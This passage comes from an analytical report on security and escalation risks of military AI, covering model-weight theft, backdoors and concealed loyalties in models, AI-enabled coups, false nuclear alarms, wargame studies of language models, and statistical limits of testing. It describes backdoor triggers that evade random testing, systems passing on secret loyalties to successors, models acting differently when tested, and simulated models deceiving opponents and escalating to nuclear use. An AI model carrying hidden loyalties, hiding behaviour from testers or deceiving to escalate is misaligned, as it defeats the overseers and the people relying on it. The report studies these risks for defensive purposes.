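People who work for a supplier's own suppliers can also gain unauthorised access. In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They had used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the model or reached customer data. However, the route had been open for several weeks before the tip revealed it.

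RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) points out that one model can underpin many systems with different risks, so a change at a commercial developer could affect both a targeting cell and an office assistant in the same week. The military may depend on the developer to tell it what changed. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* describes industry leaders taking a larger role in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. They know the products best, which is a reason to involve them, but they are poorly placed to report that their own company is the weak point.

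### Open-weight models from abroad

A ministry can avoid some of this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, also called weights, but can't read the ministry's questions, replace the ministry's copy or switch it off. The ministry can also scan the model's files for backdoors itself.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. A developer, or a government with influence over it, could plant a hidden behaviour before releasing the weights, and keeping the model on a private network would not remove that behaviour. The network would stop the model from sending secrets out, but a model that ranks targets could do harm without sending anything out.

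In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote code with severe security flaws in 19% of ordinary cases, but in about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this. The link might have been a side effect of training the model to follow China's political rules. The faulty code would cause a customer the same problem whether or not DeepSeek intended it, but the customer would need to know the cause to decide whether to trust the developer's next model.

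### Stealing a model's weights

An enemy who steals a closed model's weights has an exact copy on which to rehearse deceptions. They can also retrain the copy to drop its refusals and use it for their own planning or hacking. The theft isn't capture in itself, because it doesn't change the copy the military is using.

An intruder who can change the files, not just copy them, could plant a backdoor before delivery. Customers can detect tampering in transit by comparing a digital fingerprint of the files they receive with the developer's. But the fingerprints will still match if the intruder changed the files before the developer computed its fingerprint.

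A large model's size helps defenders by slowing theft. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill a terabyte, which an intruder could copy in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. If the servers' outgoing connection allowed only 100 kilobytes a second, copying would take about 116 days. Limiting the connection doesn't protect knowledge of how to build a model, which RAND, the US research organisation, notes can leak through conversations or a visible screen.

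An enemy can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training a new model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling US models through millions of requests, many routed through proxies. The imitation has different weights, so it is less useful for rehearsing attacks than a stolen original.

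*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels usually used to measure protection against theft. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, and level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack.

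In December 2026 the Financial Times described security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, calling this "well below what you need" against a state like China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair objection to the precise rating.

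Anthropic's own admissions support the main conclusion more strongly than the anonymous accounts of the reviews do, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. When Anthropic adopted stricter security in May 2025, it did not require the measures to withstand sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target it specifically. Its risk report of August 2026 again put such attackers "out of scope" and added that no frontier developer is secure against them.

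The gap between level 3 and a state attacker may also offer less protection than it used to. Anthropic first documented a method of running intrusions with AI in a suspected state campaign in November 2025. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Attackers also don't need an account with a US company. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to have weak safeguards and hacking abilities comparable to those of Anthropic's own Mythos class.

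In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of supply chains and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. Some of the work, such as building secure data centres, has to start years before anyone benefits. Armed forces that adopt commercial models in the meantime should assume that a determined state could obtain a copy.

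### The malware on Ukrainian soldiers' devices

Attackers have already targeted command applications in the field. In August 2023 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had blocked an attempt by Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, to enter the system that Ukrainian forces use to share combat data. According to the SBU, Russian troops had captured Android tablets on the battlefield, and the hackers planned to use the tablets' existing access to spread malware to other devices. The SBU found nearly ten samples of malware.

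Later that month Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published an analysis of the malware, which they named Infamous Chisel. It replaced an Android system component so that it would run whenever the device started. It searched the device for files, including data from applications specific to the Ukrainian military, and periodically sent them out. It also scanned the local network and opened a hidden connection over Tor, an anonymity network, through which an operator could regain access to the device. The agencies rated its parts as low to medium in sophistication and saw little effort to conceal the malware, perhaps because many Android devices have no software that would detect it.

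The technical evidence shows that the malware could steal data and keep access to devices, but it is unclear how much it stole. The SBU says it stopped the operation, while the allied agencies described a campaign that had used the malware against military devices, so the malware had probably infected some. No public evidence shows that Sandworm altered the combat picture or that Ukraine lost troops because of the theft.

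An earlier case shows the risk of guessing at such effects. In 2016 CrowdStrike reported that Russian malware had infected an Android app that Ukrainian gunners used to aim howitzers, and linked it to the loss of more than 80% of the guns. After the research institute whose figures it had used objected, CrowdStrike cut the estimate to between 15% and 20%. Ukraine's army denied that the malware had caused any losses.

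### Loyalties hidden inside a system

People authorized to run a system can misuse their access to take control of it. A database administrator can change a record with their own password. A commander's office can alter the workflow so that a strike needs one approval instead of three, which removes two people who might have refused. Neither change requires skill in AI, and logging won't deter insiders who can edit or delete the logs.

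A developer could build a concealed loyalty into a system, so that it serves one person or group while appearing to serve its owner. A decision-support system with such a loyalty might give a low rank to any report that a particular general's troops were moving towards the capital. Its other assessments would be sound, so its users would have good reason to trust it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help a leader seize a state. Doing so has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, for example, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need those people's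 consent.

The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist on military systems that obey them personally, citing an emergency as justification. A developer or an intruder could give systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on if they helped to build their successors. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts in strategy, weapons design and hacking. The authors don't think a plotter would need to control the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces stayed out.

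They propose that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with a coup, train AI systems to follow them, and let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties. They also propose that several institutions have access to the strongest AI, and that armed forces avoid relying on one supplier or one chain of control.

### Objections to the coup argument

Most military AI in 2026 still recommends actions that people carry out. A leader who captured a system like Maven would control a list of targets but no troops, so the full argument applies only to forces that don't yet exist, but a weaker version applies now. With Maven, about 20 people can reportedly do the work of a targeting cell of some 2,000. If each person independently had a 1% chance of refusing or exposing an unlawful order, at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly do so, but the chance that at least one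 of the 20 would is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Real refusals aren't independent, since people take courage from each other, but a leader could also find 20 loyal people more easily than 2,000.

Another objection is that a secret loyalty would be hard to build and to hide. Hu and colleagues' backdoor ran a fixed command, but a loyal system would have to recognise what helps its master in situations that nobody foresaw. Many engineers would also have chances to notice the loyalty. Some evidence suggests that auditors could find it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, without its weights or training data, and many military buyers are in that position. The hidden objective was also much simpler than political loyalty, and the teams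 knew there was something to look for.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups succeed when the plotters convince the rest of the armed forces that they have already won, because soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and join the side they expect to prevail. This is a reason to doubt that machines could replace soldiers' consent, since a few robots loyal to the plotters would achieve little if everyone else expected the coup to fail. But Singh's account also makes control over information more important, and a common command platform shows every headquarters where its own side's units are. A plotter who could remove brigades loyal to the government from the platform's map, or show them surrendering, might not need the robots. Officers could still telephone each other unless the plotter also controlled the telephone network.

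Training military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than relying on soldiers, who have often obeyed such orders. But someone has to decide which orders count as unlawful and train the system accordingly. If a company does this, it gains a veto over an elected government, which is part of what Anthropic and the Pentagon have been arguing about. An enemy could also exploit the rule by planting false reports that make a lawful order to defend the capital look like the start of a coup.

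## How one failure can escalate a conflict

False reports of a coup could turn a country's forces against each other, and false reports about a foreign enemy could start or widen a war. Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more severe although neither side chose that result. A 2023 CSET policy brief describes several ways an AI failure could cause it. An attack that uses AI or interferes with an opponent's AI could set off unplanned malfunctions. Insecure or badly trained software could give leaders false information that they might act on. A government that learns someone has compromised one of its systems might also doubt that its forces would survive an attack, and strike while it still can.

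CSET points out that leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the enemy, but that they then can't be sure the AI is working.

### What one alarm means

Suppose a system checks once a day for a nuclear attack, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks. It also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the days without one, or about once every three years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

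0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Almost every alarm is false because almost every day is a day without an attack, just as most of the "launchers" a good detector finds on a motorway are trucks.

A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are fully independent. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The first alarm raises them from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 to 101, and the second raises them to nearly 10 to 1, a chance of about 91%.

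If the second sensor relies on the same model or data, its alarm may add almost no evidence of an attack, even though the officer on duty still sees two alarms. Suppose the second sensor detects 99% of attacks but repeats nine in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1, which raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%. If it repeats only one false alarm in ten, the chance rises to about 9%.

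How leaders should interpret an alarm also depends on what they believed beforehand. If they think during a crisis that the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, a single alarm from the original sensor raises it to 91%. This is reasonable if they have good grounds for the initial estimate. But if that estimate came from an AI assessment of the same satellite data that later triggered the alarm, they are counting the same evidence twice.

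### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During NORAD's false alarm of 1979, US forces began to respond before officers had finished checking the satellites and radars. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers ended the alert within minutes.

In June 1980, US warning screens showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was putting false digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. As in the 1979 false alarm, the sensors showed no attack, and screens at different headquarters disagreed. Three days later the same fault caused another false alarm.

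The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was harder to check because the sensors were wrong. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the exhaust of five US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real US attack would involve far more. Ground radars later detected nothing. Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez writes that reporting an attack would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. That is probably too strong, since Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate and could have waited for the radars. But relations with Washington were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner weeks earlier.

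The American faults of 1979 and 1980 both arose between the sensors and the screens, so officers could find them by checking what the sensors had recorded. Software that fuses sensor data into a single assessment sits in the same place. If officers can see only the assessment, they cannot make the same check.

### How AI could reduce false alarms

ORF, an Indian research organisation, argues that AI could also improve early warning by processing information more accurately, which could reduce false alarms and potentially prevent accidental launches. If AI cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 0.1% to 0.01% without missing more attacks, a false alarm would occur about once every 27 years, and the chance that an alarm signalled a real attack would rise from 1% to 9%.

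Software could plausibly have helped in all three historical cases. It could have compared NORAD's screens with the raw data, flagged missile counts that changed in ways no real attack would produce, or warned Petrov that the sun's angle could create reflections. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so matching data faster could also give leaders more time to check the result.

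Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that AI might also make surprise attacks harder to prepare. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US intelligence and satellite imagery revealed the troop build-up, and the US shared this information with its allies. But the ability to find troops could also help a state find an opponent's missile launchers. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI could weaken deterrence by making states less confident that they could retaliate after an attack. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground has more reason to launch them on a warning that might be false.

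Testing is another obstacle because there are no records of a large nuclear attack. Developers can estimate the rate of false alarms from decades of records, since almost every day in them is a day without an attack, but they can't estimate the detection rate this way. Scharre says training data has the same problem, because nobody knows what a surprise attack would look like. Developers have to use simulated attacks instead, so a model with very few false alarms might still miss a real attack that differs from the simulations.

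### Recommendations to strike first

Predicting that an opponent will attack is harder than detecting missiles in flight. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate how likely a surprise US attack was. According to Scharre, it used indicators such as the whereabouts of American leaders and the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to send in reports even when they had learned nothing, which made much of the data worthless. A modern system could process far more data, but if it estimated a 70% chance of attack, nobody could check whether attacks follow seven out of ten such estimates.

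A modest error in such an estimate could reverse a recommendation. Suppose a government expects to suffer 100 units of damage if the enemy strikes first. It expects 60 if it strikes first itself, because some enemy weapons would survive, and none if it waits and no attack comes. If p is the chance of an enemy attack, striking first reduces the expected damage when

100 × p > 60

or when p is above 60%. If the true chance is 40% and the software reports 70%, a planner who follows this calculation will recommend a war that would probably not have happened. The opponent may then see bombers moving and raise its own estimate of the chance of attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

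The calculation leaves out ways to reduce the danger without striking, such as moving forces to safer places or calling the other side. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that algorithms will neglect creative solutions when they give commanders under pressure a menu of options. A planner could require the software to include options that buy time, but commanders would still have to consider them safe enough to choose.

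An ordinary targeting error can also escalate a war if the target is linked to nuclear forces. A record might list a bunker as an army communications post but omit that it also relays orders to nuclear forces. The attacker would believe it had hit a conventional target, while the defender might think the attacker had begun trying to destroy its nuclear forces. Kimball says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a nuclear site. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. If Kimball is right, such a strike doesn't always lead to nuclear war, but one case doesn't show that the risk is low.

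### Two automated systems and the "flash war"

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's and the other at about 1.27 times, so each full round of changes raised the prices by about 27%. Although neither program malfunctioned, one copy eventually cost more than $23 million, a price neither seller wanted.

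Two armed forces could get into a similar loop. If one side answers each action with one that is a times as severe, and the other answers with one that is b times as severe, the severity after n rounds is

starting severity × (a × b)ⁿ

The exchange dies down if a × b, the product of the two sides' response multipliers, is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.1, neither response looks extreme, but after ten rounds the severity is about 16 times its starting level. Those rounds contain 20 responses, which take 20 hours if people spend an hour approving each one, long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone. Software that responds in ten seconds completes them in just over three minutes.

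Scharre calls such a conflict a "flash war", after the flash crashes in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 the main US share index fell by about 9% during the day, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall. An exchange can impose a pause on every trader, but Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

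The case for a flash war still rests on an analogy with financial markets. Weapons have to travel, and forces run out of them, so a conflict on land or at sea can't escalate as fast as prices can move. Scharre expects that combat won't outpace human thought for decades. He notes that people still control most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, and that navies have rarely used the automatic modes of their air defences in combat. He thinks cyberwarfare will probably adopt AI fastest, because it already moves at machine speed. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* observes that most writing on AI and future war focuses more on such risks than on the advantages AI could give states in bargaining.

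With decision-support systems, a person still has to approve each response and can break the loop. But if officers on both sides approve nearly everything within seconds, the exchange could grow almost as quickly as one between machines. Requiring higher-level approval for responses above a set severity would slow the exchange even if only one side did it, because it would lower either a or b.

### Attacks on an opponent's AI

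An attacker can lose control of a cyberattack even when it works as designed. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence spread the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware then moved between company networks and disabled computers at the Danish shipping firm Maersk, the US drug company Merck and several Russian businesses. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion.

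Tampering with an AI model could be even less predictable, because changing how a model treats one object may alter how it treats others. Suppose an attacker corrupts a defender's air-defence classifier so that it labels the attacker's bombers as airliners. The attacker tests the change on a copy of the model, but the defender has since retrained the original, and there the change also makes the model label some airliners as bombers. If the defender then shoots down a neutral country's airliner, the attacker has helped cause a crisis with that country. The defender may not know that anyone interfered, and the attacker has strong reasons not to reveal it.

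CSET's brief describes how a defender who discovers interference may escalate deliberately. Suppose engineers find hostile code in a network that carries both ordinary military messages and nuclear warnings. The intruder may only want to read the messages, but could use the same access to shut the network down. The engineers can work out what the code has done, but not what the intruder plans to do next. If leaders think they might lose their warning system within hours, they must either wait without reliable information or act while the system still works.

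CSET recommends that states commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant. This commitment would be hard to verify, since spies benefit from access to these networks. Putting nuclear warning and ordinary military traffic on separate networks would help more, because an intruder in one would threaten the other less, and the defender wouldn't have to trust the intruder's intentions.

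### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five language models would escalate conflicts when put in charge of imaginary countries. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, with eight AI-controlled countries in every run. All five escalated at the start, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the course of any scenario. Some occasionally took extreme actions. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated in simulations.

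In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

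At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of a strategic nuclear strike occurred in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in about one in six games without one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the other differences between scenarios. But a tester who tried only the games without deadlines would have considered GPT-5.2 cautious.

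Payne also simulated accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its lesser choices to that level. Some models tried to take advantage of their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

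The rules of the game favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game. Escalating was therefore a good way to win, but a real leader would not expect a similar reward for using nuclear weapons. No humans played under the same rules, so the 95% figure can't show that models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

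*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use with a different method. It asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording, put every question to each model five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Each model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers.

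Part of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and each side reacting to the other.

In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not have known that asking again could produce the opposite advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, however, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

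The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear policies, but a difference that depends on language is harder to justify. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in a game about two invented countries, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

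Few studies directly compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the human teams broadly agreed, but differed significantly in some individual actions and strategies. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to how its simulated teams behaved. A military staff that used these models to rehearse an opponent's reactions could therefore prepare for a much more typical opponent than the one it faced.

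Simulations like these can show that a model's advice changes with a deadline or the language used, or by chance, but not how often a model in a real headquarters would recommend a nuclear strike. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer a direct question about launching one, but all nine took part when he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A military system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues say could change its behaviour. To learn whether bad advice changes officers' decisions, researchers would have to give it to some officers in an exercise, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions.

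### The "always/never" requirement

Nuclear commanders want weapons that always work when a leader has authorised their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict, as the earlier example of two independent sensors shows. If a country treats an alarm from either sensor as an attack, it will detect 99.99% of attacks but have a false alarm about every 500 days. If it requires alarms from both, it will have a false alarm only about once in 2,700 years but miss about one attack in 50. Launch procedures involve the same trade-off, since every extra approval makes an unauthorised launch less likely but slows an authorised one.

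Automation could help a country retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders or cut their communications, but it would also remove people who might stop a mistaken launch. All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will remain in control. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

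| State | Recent statement | What it says humans will control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement in the field of nuclear weapons |
| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems; in 2024, the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | 2024 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
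| France | 2026, citing a 2022 commitment | The same as the United Kingdom |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |

India's statement would allow a decision-support model to filter every warning that reached the prime minister, as long as a human made the decision. The US, British and French statements also cover the steps that inform a decision, but the Arms Control Association says states have no agreed definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

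Nuclear-armed states have been less willing to accept other states' broader demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The UN General Assembly made this demand in resolution 80/23 (reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*), which it passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

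In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Eight days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

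These commitments would make a launch without human approval less likely, if states keep them. They do much less to prevent a launch based on a false warning, because a president who orders one is still exercising human control. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

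Time may be the hardest of these to provide. A missile from a nearby submarine could arrive in about 10 to 15 minutes, and the warning and discussion would take up some of that time. Kimball proposes that nuclear states move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A country whose submarines could still retaliate the next day doesn't have to launch in response to an alarm, so its leaders could wait to see whether any missiles arrive.

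## What testing, monitoring and fallback can establish

Before an armed force adopts a decision-support system, it has to judge how often the software will be wrong and in which conditions. Most of the evidence comes from testing. Officials then decide whether that evidence is strong enough and whether it is safe to connect the software to a military network. Once the system is in use, someone has to notice if its performance gets worse, and staff need another way to work if it does.

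### Test data that developers never see

The most detailed public US procedure is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, or trying out a system in realistic conditions. It applies to AI-enabled systems in general, so it can cover the target-recommending software that Directive 3000.09 excludes.

The manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and adjust its settings with another. They share a third with government testers so that both measure performance in the same way. The testers keep the fourth secret from the developers. It can't contain any example from the other sets, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. Secrecy matters because a developer who learns that a model failed on ten pictures of launchers in snow can add them to the training data. The model will then pass the test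 but may still miss other launchers in snow.

Testers must also examine the whole system with people using it, including whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This comes close to measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch. Live-fire tests, which examine whether a system survives an attack, must include data poisoning and adversarial inputs designed to fool the model.

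However, the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so it covers the image detectors in Maven but not the language models used alongside them.

British rules are less specific about test data. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and bases the level of scrutiny on the risk. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life but leave the method to each member.

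### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers show a detector 3,000 representative images and it makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. For any large number of trials without a failure, n, it is roughly 3/n. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

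A system with a failure rate of 0.1% that nominates 1,000 targets a day will get one wrong each day on average. To show that a system makes no more than one error every 100 days at that rate of use, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) notes that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties where a physical system might need only a few test conditions.

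The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 images come from 30 flights, the 100 images from each flight share the same light, terrain and camera. With a correlation of just 0.1 between results from the same flight, the test is worth only about

3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 275

independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1%.

### When the bound no longer applies

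The bound holds only under conditions like those in the test. Suppose a detector never fails in clear weather but fails on 20% of images taken in fog. If it is tested only in clear weather, it will get a perfect score. In a month when half the images are foggy, it will fail on 10% of all images, a hundred times the bound.

Testers can run separate trials for each condition, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of weather, five kinds of terrain and three times of day make 60 combinations, so running 3,000 trials of each would take 180,000 in total. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

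The bound also stops applying when a supplier replaces the model, because the trials tested only the old one. A new version may be better on average but fail on images that the old one got right. Testers can rerun a detector on stored images within hours. A language model's summaries take longer to check, because someone has to compare each one with its sources. At ten minutes each, checking 3,000 summaries would take 500 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work for three people.

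The bound gives no protection against an opponent who chooses the inputs. Suppose a backdoor makes the detector ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof, and only one ordinary image in a million shows that mark. The chance that 3,000 random images include it even once is

1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%, so the backdoored model will almost certainly pass. An enemy can then paint the mark on every truck, and the detector may miss them all.

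Red-teaming is a better way to look for such weaknesses. Testers act as the enemy and search for inputs that make the system fail. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but finding none may only mean that the testers lacked the skill, time or access. In Anthropic's 2025 audit experiment, the only team that missed the model's hidden objective had no access to its weights or training data. A model may also behave differently when its inputs look like a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

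In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper on how the US armed services buy AI, Courtney (2026) warns that a system could pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack, because the manual doesn't make red-teaming a formal phase of model testing. Courtney is right, because the manual lists performance under attack only as something that testing at that stage "may include". But testing under the live-fire requirement could still expose the weakness later, if the programme undergoes it and the testers have enough time.

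### The assurance case

An assurance case, in the Pentagon definition that Courtney quotes, is a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. For example, the main claim might be that a detector is fit to nominate vehicles over open desert in clear daylight, with an analyst checking each nomination. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the detector's error rate is below 0.1% on independent images, that analysts catch 90% of the remaining errors, and that the software warns them when visibility drops. Each claim refers to a test. If the army moves the detector to a city, anyone who reads the case can see which claims no longer have support.

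Assurance cases draw on Britain's experience with safety cases, which also shows how the method can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had left about 40% of the hazards open. An assurance case for a targeting system would need a reviewer whose job was to refute it.

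There is also no common standard for how much evidence is enough. According to Courtney, each US service sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios. If the Air Force certified software that predicts engine faults, the Navy would not even have to read the evidence before testing the same software for ship turbines.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the more basic objection that nobody has agreed how much risk from military AI is acceptable. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and designers could measure a reactor against that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" without committing to any such threshold. They also reject average human performance as a substitute, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

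In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) want testers to compare target recognition software with human analysts, as the 18th Airborne Corps did with Maven in 2024. A commander choosing between the two needs that comparison, but the comparison doesn't cover how many targets the software nominates or whether every headquarters would share its errors.

### Thirty days and six months

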